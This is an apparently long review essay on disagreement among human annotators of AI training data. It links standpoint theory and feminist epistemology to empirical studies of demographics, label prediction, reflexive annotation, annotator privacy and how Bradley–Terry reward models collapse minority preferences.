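Toole argues that writers on the subject have confused two benefits, which depend on group membership in different ways.

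| Benefit | Source | Is membership necessary? | Is membership sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic advantage | Living in a marginalised position | Yes | No |
| Epistemic privilege | Achieving a standpoint | No | No |

People who live with oppression tend to have more evidence about it and stronger reasons to pay attention. Understanding how it works also takes reflection, which others can take part in. On this account, a white annotator who has done so might recognise the stereotype, and a Black woman who has not might miss it.

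Toole connects this to the debate about peer disagreement. On this account, peers have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. The fifth annotator has more evidence about the phrase than the other four and more practice in interpreting it, so she is not their peer on this item. She has less reason to defer to them, and they have reason to move towards her view if they can tell that she is better placed to judge.

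Her label combines a factual claim, that people use the phrase to excuse withholding help, with a moral judgment that this use is demeaning. The theses mostly explain how she might know the fact. They do not show that she is better at deciding how much it should count against the reference, although someone who has seen the consequences may understand the harm more clearly.

### Routes that assume less

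Someone could reject standpoint theory and still expect social position to affect what people know. Feminist empiricists hold that experience provides evidence and that people in different positions have different experiences. On their account, the fifth annotator has simply observed more uses of the phrase. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept standpoint theory but say this weaker view supports a similar argument. They cite the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that any empiricist should share many of standpoint theory's commitments.

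Feminist empiricism began among scientists who thought sexist findings resulted from bad science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology* describes how assumptions about gender served as evidence in widely accepted theories in anthropology, biology and psychology. Early feminist empiricists wanted researchers to apply existing methods more carefully. Harding replies that even careful use of those methods doesn't expose assumptions the whole profession shares.

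The two theories suggest different remedies for the split over the reference. If the other four lack only evidence, showing them examples of how people use the phrase should change some of their labels. If they also lack a skill, examples may not be enough, just as a patient who has seen a few X-rays still cannot read one. A team could test this by giving annotators examples and then checking whether they recognise the stereotype in new texts.

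The philosopher Helen Longino, whose views Harding describes as a more sophisticated feminist empiricism, argues that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. For example, someone who assumes that men's hunting drove human evolution will see chipped stones from early human sites as hunting tools, while someone who assumes that women's gathering did will see them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. A researcher may not notice such an assumption, but a critic who does not share it can point it out.

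For Longino, objectivity comes from criticism within a community. A community is more objective if it has recognised places for criticism, if its members change their views in response, if they share public standards that critics can appeal to, and if they have equal intellectual authority. People who label texts alone may share written guidelines, but they usually have nowhere to criticise a label and nobody who has to respond. Their votes count equally, but this doesn't give them an equal chance to persuade each other.

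On this account, the fifth annotator can be useful without any special advantage, because she does not share the assumption that calling someone strong is a compliment. Even a critic who turns out to be wrong can help by making the others defend an assumption they had not noticed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, standpoint theory, feminist empiricism and feminist postmodernism have converged over time. Bueter (2024) argues in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that research needs people with different social positions and values, but that this is not enough unless institutions also give them a fair hearing.

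### What diverse groups do differently

Research in psychology and organisational science provides evidence that does not depend on any theory of oppression. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe two ways social diversity can help a group. One is that people from different backgrounds often have different knowledge and approach problems differently, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. This helps with complex or uncertain tasks but may make little difference to routine ones, such as counting how often a name appears in a document.

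People also behave differently in diverse groups. Members of a socially similar group tend to assume that they all know the same things, so they share less information. They also feel more pressure to conform, and they resist disagreement more strongly when it comes from one of their own. People who expect others to see things differently prepare better and explain more. Diversity can also cause friction and misunderstanding, and its benefits depend on a culture in which people feel able to disagree.

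"Diverse" can mean several things, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, point out. Adapting their example, suppose that 40% of a population belongs to group A and 20% to each of groups B, C and D. Group A has long held most of the power, and others have excluded group D from important decisions. A team could recruit either of these panels of ten annotators:

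| Panel | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

On an egalitarian measure, which rewards an even balance between groups, the panels are equally diverse because they have the same group sizes, only assigned to different groups. On a representative measure, which rewards matching the population, the first panel scores higher. A matching panel would have four members from A and two from each other group, so the team would have to replace two people in the first panel but four in the second. On a normic measure, which rewards distance from the dominant group, the second panel is more diverse.

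Whom the team should recruit depends on why it wants diversity. It needs a representative panel if it wants to estimate how the population divides. If it wants to find harms that group A tends to overlook, it has more reason to recruit from group D. Standpoint theorists would add that six members of group D may not have the relevant standpoint.

### Perspectival homogenization

Fazelpour and Fleisher combine these lines of research and apply them to AI development. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any part of the development process that removes or weakens relevant disagreement without justification. A majority vote can remove a minority label, while a weighted average may only reduce its influence. Homogenization can also happen before labeling, if the team recruits similar people, or afterwards, if it publishes only the final labels.

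This problem differs from the concern that many companies will use the same AI model and make the same mistakes. Several content moderation systems could each have the problem even if each ignored a different minority and their mistakes had little in common.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want teams to look for homogenization at every stage of development instead of waiting for the finished system to fail. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and test it. The people who collect labels may not be able to predict how the model will behave, but they can control how they handle disagreement.

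They give four reasons to think that disagreement can improve knowledge:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task and exchange more of it.
- Some of the dissenters may have a standpoint that helps them notice what others miss.
- People who disagree have to give reasons, and each side looks for evidence that the other would overlook.
- Disagreement is higher-order evidence, so it can warn a team not to be too confident in its labels or in a model trained on them.

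The evidence cited for the third reason is research on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of several cards to turn over to test a rule. Groups whose members disagree do better at problems like this, partly because each side defends its own answer and looks for flaws in the other's. These problems have a right answer that people can usually recognise once someone explains it. A dispute about fairness may have no such answer, so the research is better evidence about factual disputes than about moral ones.

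All four reasons also apply to tasks that are not subjective. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that medical experts disagree about clinical data for reasons that can be informative. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour need to know about the technology, possible attackers and vulnerable users, and few know about all three. In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator sees that an AI answer creates a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. As with the coded insult, a majority vote would discard her answer even though it is the only informed one.

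The argument for treating disagreement as evidence therefore does not depend on values being relative. If anything, it is stronger for questions of fact, because a team can later check whether the dissenter was right.

### Why labelling alone loses much of the benefit

Most annotators work alone and never learn how the others answered. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that this prevents many of the benefits they describe, because those benefits come from people exchanging reasons. Neither a more diverse panel nor a better formula for combining the labels solves the problem. Fazelpour and Fleisher make the same criticism of newer methods that look for answers acceptable to several groups. If the groups never talk, the team may find an answer that all the groups accept without learning why they disagreed.

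Under the usual design, the fifth annotator only marks the reference "demeaning." The team sees one unusual label and may suspect carelessness. If the form also asked for a reason, she could write that people say this when they have already decided not to help. The team could then show her reason to the other four and ask them to judge the reference again.

If three of them change their labels, missing information or an unfamiliar idea probably caused much of the split. If they accept that people use the phrase this way but still consider this reference praise, they may disagree about how to interpret it or how much the stereotype matters. The team learns more from either result than from the original four-to-one vote.

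Annotators can benefit from each other's disagreement without meeting. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest showing them a dissenter's written reasons or letting them start from a colleague's answer. A team can also choose who sees whose reasons, so that annotators encounter disagreement where it is most useful without holding a full discussion. Similarly, annotators in the VariErr study read each other's explanations without names.

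However, Condorcet's theorem assumes that people judge independently, and they no longer do so once they exchange reasons. A confident speaker can also mislead a whole group. A team can limit the damage by collecting labels before and after the exchange. Comparing the two sets shows which labels changed but, as in VariErr, it does not show whether a good argument or pressure to agree changed them.

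The research on diverse groups may not transfer easily to crowd work either. It suggests that people need a culture where they can disagree openly, but many annotators are strangers on short contracts who worry about losing pay if they stand out. Fazelpour and Fleisher make a philosophical argument that draws on studies of other kinds of groups, so it gives good reasons to try such designs but does not show how much they would improve a dataset.

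### The charge of essentialism

Critics object that standpoint theory treats all members of a group as if they thought alike. Harding answers that there is no typical woman's life from which feminist thought begins, because women differ in class, ethnicity, religion and sexuality, and their interests sometimes conflict. People can also contribute to a group's standpoint without belonging to the group, as Hegel did without being a slave and Marx did without being an industrial worker. Harding expects men to produce feminist knowledge after learning to think from women's lives.

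The achievement thesis supports the same reply. If people have to develop a standpoint through shared reflection, they cannot have it merely because of their gender or ethnicity. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn against assuming that recruiting more annotators from a marginalised group will bring in the relevant knowledge. The new annotators may not have had the chance to develop it, and the team may wrongly believe that it has included the group's perspective.

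This answers the objection to the theory but leaves a problem for researchers who record a few fixed facts about each annotator, such as age, gender and nationality. Arzberger and colleagues argue that recording such facts can itself essentialise people, because different parts of a person's background affect their judgment of different texts. An annotator's gender might influence how she reads the job reference, while her experience as a manager might matter more when she reads about the restaurant shifts.

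### If all knowledge is partial

Another objection, which philosophers call the bias paradox, is that standpoint theory undermines itself. If every view is partial, so is the view that marginalised people see some things more clearly, and nobody can compare their views with other people's from a neutral position.

Harding replies that partial views can still differ in quality. People in different social positions believe different things, but it does not follow that all their beliefs are equally good. Claims that women are biologically unfit to take part in government, for example, conflict with feminist claims just as flat-earth claims conflict with round-earth claims. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as being accountable to what is real. Standpoint theorists, Kukla explains, have tried to give an account of objectivity without a view from nowhere, by arguing that different standpoints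 give different access to objective truths. Harding also applies standpoint theory to itself and expects more useful theories to replace it one day.

The job reference example shows how people could compare two partial views. The fifth annotator can explain why the phrase sounds like praise to people who have only heard it used that way, so her account covers both reactions, as Nagel's method requires. The other four might say she is oversensitive, which would also explain the disagreement. Without needing a view from nowhere, researchers could help decide between the explanations by studying when people use the phrase and what happens afterwards to the women they describe with it.

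The reply is less convincing for the moral part of the dispute. Annotators who agree about how people use the phrase may still disagree about whether a well-meant reference is demeaning, and further study of the phrase might not settle that. A standpoint theorist who also claims an advantage on moral questions needs to explain what makes one moral judgment more accurate than another.

### Finding the people who know better

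Even if some people have an advantage, a team may be unable to identify them. Lidal Dror, whose work Toole discusses, points out that marginalised people can accept the ideology that justifies their treatment, or have motives for not seeing it clearly. Someone may also be marginalised in one respect and powerful in another. If two Black women disagree about the reference, their demographics do not show which is right.

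Toole's comparison with expertise offers a partial answer. People choose a mechanic or a doctor by their training, and a team could look for similar signs of relevant experience. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, which makes it more likely that some participants have the relevant standpoint. But a team can't check a judgment about what is demeaning as easily as a customer can check a mechanic's repairs, and it may already be taking a side when it chooses one advocacy group over another.

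In Harding's version of the theory, marginalised lives provide questions rather than answers. The team therefore does not have to establish that the fifth annotator is the expert. It only has to take her question seriously and find out whether people use the phrase to excuse withholding help. This helps more in research, where someone can investigate, than when a team must choose a label by the end of the day.

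### Deferring to whoever is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory, calling them "entirely unobjectionable" in the abstract of a talk, *Being-in-the-Room* (2020). Táíwò criticises how people apply them, which is often by deferring to any member of a marginalised group who happens to be present. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand over a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò recognised her good intentions but flinched at the offer.

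One problem with deferring to people because of their social position is selection. Holy Cross' *Elite Capture and Epistemic Deference* (2022), a notice of a talk by Táíwò, describes the people most affected by injustice as disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or among the 44% of the world's population without internet access. Few of them are in the room when people make decisions. The members of their group who are in the room may have had very different lives, so deferring to them can give more power to the group's best-placed members. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), an interview with Táíwò, adds that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people working towards the same goal.

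Online annotation selects people even more directly. Arzberger and colleagues adjusted their recruitment to include more combinations of gender, ethnicity and ability, but participants still needed internet access, a Prolific account, fluent English and a good approval rating from earlier work. The researchers excluded two people who answered in Spanish because they could not interpret the responses reliably. These ordinary quality controls also keep out some of the people whose situations differ most from the researchers' own.

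Defenders of standpoint theory can reply that it never required deference. Haraway insists on examining the views of people with little power, and Harding asks members of dominant groups to learn from marginalised people and take part in shared work. In the essay in The Philosopher, Táíwò grants that deference responds to real experiences of being ignored or silenced. Táíwò's alternative, "constructive epistemology", puts more weight on what people achieve together than on who gets to speak.

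Toole's comparison with expertise makes the issue harder, since people normally defer to experts. A driver lets a mechanic repair the engine without debating the repair first, but the driver has some evidence of the mechanic's skill. A team has similar evidence if it lets the fifth annotator decide because she has studied the stereotype or can explain how it works. If it lets her decide only because she is the one Black woman on the panel, it makes the mistake Táíwò describes, even if her label is correct.

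## Recording social position and measuring what it explains

A team needs some information about the fifth annotator to take her social position into account when it interprets her label of the job reference. Some researchers ask every annotator the same demographic questions, some infer a profile from the labels a person has already given, and a few ask annotators to explain how their background affected each judgment. Demographic answers and inferred profiles can go straight into a model, so researchers have measured how much each improves the model's predictions. The evidence on annotators' own accounts comes mainly from one small qualitative study.

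### The same questions for everyone

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. The more balanced of the dataset's two parts contains 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into a harmful answer. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups formed by crossing three age ranges with four racial or ethnic categories. They later removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each judged all 350 conversations, whereas most projects have three to five people judge each item. After finishing, raters reported their gender, race or ethnicity, and age group, and could decline any question.

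Everyone judged the same conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from differences in the material they saw. Aroyo and colleagues treat the demographic fields as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. The proxies are coarse, and even this unusually large panel has fewer than nine people per group on average. The findings also depend on the choice of statistic. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share who chose the most popular answer.

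*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records much more about each person. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They first completed a survey about their demographics and their experience with chatbots, and described in their own words how an AI should behave and what they valued in life. They could also describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers later sorted these answers into categories. In the conversations, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses the profiles to adapt models to individual users, and notes that few datasets have the features needed to do this.

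PRISM is less suitable than DICES for comparing groups. Participants chose their own topics, so two groups may give different ratings because they had different conversations. The qualities that participants called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Although participants came from many countries, the sample contains only English speakers and is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

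### Profiles inferred from past labels

A team with many labels from the same person can look for patterns in those labels without asking about demographics. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether such patterns exist among the four annotators of the VariErr inference dataset. They trained a classifier to predict which of the four had written a given label and explanation, then tested it on items not used in training, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

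A first version, which represented each item, label and explanation together as a list of numbers, was right only 41.9% of the time, because explanations of the same pair of sentences resemble each other whoever writes them. The researchers then represented the sentences separately and removed the part of each annotation's representation that pointed in the same direction as the sentences', which raised accuracy to 56.5%. Averaging many annotations by one person helped much more. In this test, accuracy rose from 57.3% with one annotation to 96.4% with 50, because differences in content between items averaged out and the person's habits remained.

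The classifier therefore detected stable differences between people, but nothing in the data links those differences to social position. One annotator wrote the longest explanations. Another chose "neutral" most often and used more words like "might". Habits like these can help predict a person's next label, but they don't show why the person chose it or whether others with the same background would agree. Arzberger and colleagues also criticise inferring profiles from behaviour because it makes workers objects of prediction and gives them no chance to interpret their own judgments.

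### Demographics compared with individual history

If social position strongly affects how people judge, a model given an annotator's demographics should predict that person's labels better. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found no such improvement. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model shared most of its structure across annotators but had a separate final layer for each person. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same extra layers, but the researchers assigned annotators to the groups at random to check whether any gain came from the model's larger size rather than from the demographics.

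For women, the average score out of 100 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with the random groups. For men, the averages were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, respectively. No difference between versions was statistically significant for any group the researchers reported.

The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. For example, white annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but this need not be true of every white annotator. The experiment tested only what demographics added to each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person, which the basic model had already learned from. It also considered one attribute at a time and used a broad definition of toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographic information to help more with texts about the groups in question.

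In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared information about annotators' demographics with information about their individual identity. They combined datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained a language model on four versions of the input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; and the text with both the demographics and the ID number.

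When the test used new texts but annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, neither demographics nor numbers helped more than negligibly. The numbers could not have helped, because the model had never seen them before. But if it had learned how age or education affects people's judgments, it should have been able to apply this to new annotators.

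The researchers explained the puzzle by separating annotators whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data from those with a common combination. The gains were largest for the unique annotators, with no consistent gain for the others. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her and learn her personal habits. It would appear to have learned something about Hispanic women, but it would be no better at predicting how another Hispanic woman would respond.

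### Small effects that matter for groups

The results so far concern single labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that single labels are the wrong place to look for the effect. They divide each label into three parts:

label = baseline + demographic deviation + residual

The baseline is how a broad group of people would judge the text. The demographic deviation is how far people with the annotator's demographic profile tend to differ from the baseline on this text. The residual is everything else about the annotator and the occasion, and it averages zero.

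Suppose 40% of all annotators call a text offensive, but 45% of women do. A model that ignores gender predicts 0.40 for each woman, and one that uses gender predicts 0.45. A single woman's label is either 1 or 0, so both predictions will be far off. The expected squared error is 0.2500 without gender and 0.2475 with it, which is only 1% lower.

Now suppose the models predict the share of 100 women who will call the text offensive. The residuals of different women partly cancel out. If the residuals of n women are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², and their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. For 100 women, the variance falls from 0.2475 to about 0.0025. The five-point deviation does not shrink, because all the women share it, so the first model's expected error is 0.0050 and the second's is 0.0025. Using gender now halves the error, even though gender is no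 more informative than before.

In three datasets, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in labels for the same item a single demographic attribute, such as age or gender, could explain. The most any attribute explained was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN, and 6.2% in D3CODE, whose annotators come from 21 countries. Annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

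Small percentages of explained variation like these can accompany large divisions between groups. If two groups are the same size, and 40% of one and 60% of the other call a text offensive, the labels have a variance of 0.25. The difference between the groups accounts for only 0.01 of that 0.25, or 4%. Two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48% of the time, yet majority votes in the two groups would give opposite answers. Demographics that explain at most a small share of the variation are therefore a poor way to predict one person's label, but the groups may still disagree.

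The researchers then asked nine language models to predict labels, either from the text alone or from the text and the annotator's demographic profile. In a third version, the models also had to reason about how people with that profile might read the text. Accuracy in this table is the average of accuracy on offensive cases and accuracy on inoffensive cases.

| Prediction | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
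|---|---|---|---|
| One person's label: accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's majority: accuracy | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| The population's majority: accuracy | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| A group's share: squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| The population's share: squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Profiles made almost no difference to predictions of individual labels, but they clearly reduced the error in the predicted share of annotators giving a label. The improvement for the whole population is surprising, because deviations above and below the baseline should largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that the models had overestimated agreement. For 16.8% of items in the real data, fewer than 10% of annotators called the text offensive. The models predicted a share that low for 37.1% of items from the text alone and for about 26% with profiles. Descriptions of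 particular people seem to have led the models to predict more varied reactions.

Part of the improvement may have little to do with demographics. The text-only version receives the same input for every annotator of an item, so it should give the same answer for all of them, making its predicted share of yes answers either 0 or 1. If the true share is 0.4, almost any variation in the answers would bring the prediction closer, even variation unrelated to group differences. Testing random profiles, like the random groups in the 2023 experiment, would show how much of the gain comes from such variation.

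Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a much smaller model on individual labels, without demographics, and used it to estimate the share of people who would find each text offensive. Its squared error was 0.029, and adding demographics made it 0.030 or 0.028, depending on the method. The larger models trained with profiles had average errors of 0.037 and 0.038. For estimating how a population divides, keeping individual labels in training may therefore matter more than knowing who gave them.

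The models' explicit estimates of demographic deviations were weak. When a group's reaction to a text differed from its usual tendency, even the best version predicted the direction of the difference less than four percentage points better than chance. In one case, a model correctly predicted that a Canadian would be more sensitive than others to a post attacking Canadians. In the same reasoning, the model also suggested that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offensive language, which Wang and colleagues identify as a possible stereotype. A written explanation makes such an assumption easier to spot but does not prevent it.

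### Divisions that change from item to item

Two groups can also differ in opposite directions on different topics, and an average over all the items will hide these differences. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Elena Sirotkina examined about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 adults in the United States. Women gave higher ratings than men to 76% of the images about guns, while men gave higher ratings to 78% of the images about LGBTQ+ issues. A model that learned a single effect of gender for all topics would miss much of this variation.

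Sirotkina trained separate models for 112 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans, or young Democrats with old Republicans. Given only an image, each model predicted whether the two groups would rate it similarly or one would rate it substantially higher. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The models scored 68.7% for party and 78.9% for ideology, but only 50% to 58% for demographic attributes such as gender and age. The score for Democratic women compared with Republican women was 82.0%, so gender does not explain the political division.

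The weaker demographic results may partly reflect too little data. To check the gaps' reliability, Sirotkina randomly split each group in half and calculated every image's gap twice. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. Each party had about 30 raters per image, while an age group might have only seven to ten, too few for the residuals to average out. A second model, which used the individual ratings and the raters' other attributes, recovered some of the signal for age (scoring 68.9%) and gender (62.0%) but recovered none for income.

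The same attribute divided people on some images but not on others. Predicted ratings were mostly higher among Republicans and conservatives for an image of soldiers at the border and one of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and higher among Democrats and liberals for an image of an LGBTQ+ rally. The four attributes that Orlikowski and colleagues tested in 2025 do not include party, so a dataset can contain four demographic fields and still lack the one that matters most. But Sirotkina's images were political, and party may matter much less to how people judge the restaurant manager's shifts.

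### Asking annotators what mattered

A demographic form filled in once cannot show which part of a person's background affected which judgment. With thousands of ratings, researchers can estimate this for groups. Arzberger and colleagues instead asked each annotator, a method called reflexive annotation. They adapted an exercise that helps social scientists think about how their own background shapes their research, and tested it with 30 crowd workers. Participants were between 19 and 67 years old. Seventeen were white and ten were Black, and nine reported a disability. The procedure had three stages, which the researchers call tiers:

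1. Participants described their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted good and bad ways in which these had affected their lives, for example in education, work or relationships.
3. They rated the fairness of two short texts. They then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, attached one or more parts of their identity to each passage, and explained the connection.

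For the last step, participants could choose from 11 labels, including class, age, religion and native language, or add their own. The researchers deliberately filled the texts with details that might seem unfair. The first text was a job advertisement for an assistant to senior managers. It asked for a recent graduate with native English and "impeccable grooming", encouraged women to apply because of their "multitasking and organisational skills", and described the executive team as male-dominated. The second advertised luxury skincare. The researchers later held one-hour interviews with five participants who volunteered.

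The explanations contained information that a demographic form would have missed. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the reference to male executives, but her ethnicity when she objected that the skincare text treated darker skin as inferior. A non-binary participant added two labels to the list, for being a feminist and for being assigned female at birth. A form would also not have shown whether people drew on their own experience or on imagination. One man had never experienced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily put himself "in the shoes of someone in that situation".

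Some participants also described the limits of what they knew. A white man mentioned "occasional difficulty relating to experiences of ethnic minorities", and the woman who had cited both gender and ethnicity said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. These comments are more specific than a low confidence rating because they identify the subjects on which a person's judgment may be less reliable.

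Another participant rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she reread it, she noticed that asking for native English would exclude bilingual people who speak it perfectly. The researchers present this as a revised judgment, although the procedure had no second rating. A team that used only the ratings would record "very fair" and miss her objection.

### Where the exercise failed

The labels participants chose did not always match their reasons. The woman who noticed the language requirement also wrote that people with low incomes might feel excluded by luxury skincare. She mentioned gender norms too, but her point was mostly about class. She tagged it only "Gender (Female)", so a team searching the data for judgments connected with class would miss hers. Arzberger and colleagues suggest that people sometimes fell back on familiar categories.

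Other explanations were too short to interpret. One participant highlighted a word in the skincare text and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", without saying whether this was good or bad. Another said in an interview that she hadn't written down her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious. People also reported feelings that were not judgments of fairness. One woman said the promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another felt it called her ugly. Readers cannot check these responses against their source, because the advertisement in the paper's appendix contains neither "exclusive" nor "flawless fairness".

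Several participants found the exercise upsetting. A man recalled painful childhood memories of trying to fit in, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing personal information until the researchers reassured her about what would happen to it. Some people wrote almost nothing, including one man whose whole explanation was "Women". The researchers interpret such answers as deliberate withdrawal rather than misunderstanding, but confusion or haste could also produce them. The interviews may not settle this, because people who had withdrawn from the task were probably less likely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about it.

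### How much the accounts establish

The study shows that some crowd workers can describe connections between their lives and their judgments, and that the connections they describe can change from one text to another. With 30 participants and two texts, it cannot show how common this is. It also had no comparison group that rated the same texts without the exercise.

A comparison group matters because the exercise may create the links between identity and judgment that it records. Participants gave all their ratings after the first two stages, which were meant to "prime workers to link identity to value judgments", in the researchers' words. The form then asked how their identity had shaped their view, and told them to attach at least one part of their identity to every passage they highlighted. Someone who thought the job advertisement unfair only because it demanded long hours would still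 have had to choose one.

A team could test for this by randomly assigning some annotators to rate the texts before answering any questions about themselves. If the two groups' ratings differed, the exercise would have changed the judgments, not just recorded the reasons for them. That would not necessarily be bad, since the annotator who noticed the language requirement may have judged better because she thought longer. But the team would then be measuring opinions that people formed after considering a particular set of questions. Letting annotators answer "my identity did not affect this" would also help.

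Even without priming, people may be wrong about the reasons for their own judgments. A participant might sincerely cite the male-dominated executive team when the demand for long hours had lowered her rating. Researchers can check such explanations by changing the text. If people who cited the executive team give the same rating to a version of the advertisement without that detail, the team was probably not the reason.

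Nobody has yet trained a model on the study's output, so its value for AI development is untested. Arzberger and colleagues suggest that the accounts could help developers trace where a judgment came from and interpret disagreements. The comparisons by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest a harder test of whether the accounts help a model predict the judgments of people it has not seen, or improve predictions that already use a person's past labels. Two texts per participant are far too few for that test. Participants also worked alone, so their texts are evidence of individual experience and not of a shared standpoint.

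Some uses do not require better predictions. If an annotator explains that a language requirement excludes capable bilingual people, a team can examine that claim directly, whatever led her to think of it. Her explanation is useful here because it gives a reason, and her identity matters less.

### What the information costs

Participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts. At £9 an hour, that is £4.80 per person, or £2.40 per rating. Kirk and colleagues paid the same hourly rate for PRISM, where people took 70 minutes and gave about 46 ratings each, or roughly 23p per rating. Reflexive annotation cost about ten times as much per rating, though the tasks differ and neither figure includes the recruitment platform's fees.

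The gap would narrow in a longer project, because annotators need to complete the first two stages only once. Arzberger and colleagues propose merging those stages and using the method mainly where the stakes are high or the values are contested. A team could first collect ordinary labels for every item, then ask for explanations only where annotators were confident but disagreed. This would save money but would miss items like the job reference if all the annotators shared a blind spot.

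### Privacy and re-identification

Recording annotators' social position can make them identifiable. POPQUORN records three categories of gender, six of race, ten of age and five of education, which allow 900 combinations, but its offensiveness labels come from only 262 people. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might find her from her age, race and education, then read her judgments of every text she saw. The 2025 result on unique combinations also raises this concern, because a model that uses demographics to tell annotators apart has in effect learned to recognise individuals.

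Someone could still identify people from their written explanations if the demographic fields were removed. Chen and colleagues could tell who wrote a set of 50 explanations almost every time without using demographics. They were choosing between only four people, and the task would be much harder with thousands, but explanations in one dataset could help someone recognise the same person in another.

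Reflexive accounts combine both problems because they are free text about people's lives. Participants in the fairness study mentioned psychological difficulties and experiences of racism. Arzberger and colleagues warn of a "mosaic effect", in which details that are harmless separately reveal a sensitive fact when combined. They also warn that companies could use such profiles to target vulnerable people. PRISM asked participants not to include their names or addresses and replaced their identities with codes. These steps protect against casual identification, but someone who already knows a few facts about a participant could still identify them.

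A team that only wants to know how groups or populations judge a text may not need to publish individual profiles. It could release vote counts for each group and merge groups so small that their members could be identified. Other researchers could study group differences, but they could not model individual annotators or check whether the same people kept disagreeing. Merging would also affect the smallest groups most. In DICES, for example, the 13 multiracial raters might be merged into a larger category, although by one of the dataset's measures they agreed with each other less than any other group did.

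## What reward models do with disagreement

Standard reward-model training uses only the prompt, the two answers and the choice between them, even when a team has recorded who made each choice and how sure that person was. A firm difference of opinion therefore affects the scores in the same way as an accidental click. Several newer methods keep more of the information, but all have trouble predicting which answers people will disagree about.

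### The standard formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln P(chosen over rejected). If a share p of the annotators prefer A, the average loss for the pair is

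loss = −p ln P(A over B) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P(A over B))

This is smallest when P(A over B) equals p, which requires a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 80 choose A. The reward gap is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap is the same whether all 100 think A is better but each picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time, or 80 firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B. Asking the same annotators again could tell the two cases apart, but their answers would again split about 80 to 20 in both. Adding those answers to the training data would therefore leave the gap about the same unless the data also showed who gave each judgment.

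Many developers take a majority vote first, which makes p equal to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Further training makes the chatbot favour A for everyone. This suits all 100 people if the 20 dissenters answered by mistake, but if they meant their answers, a fifth of users get the answer they like less.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

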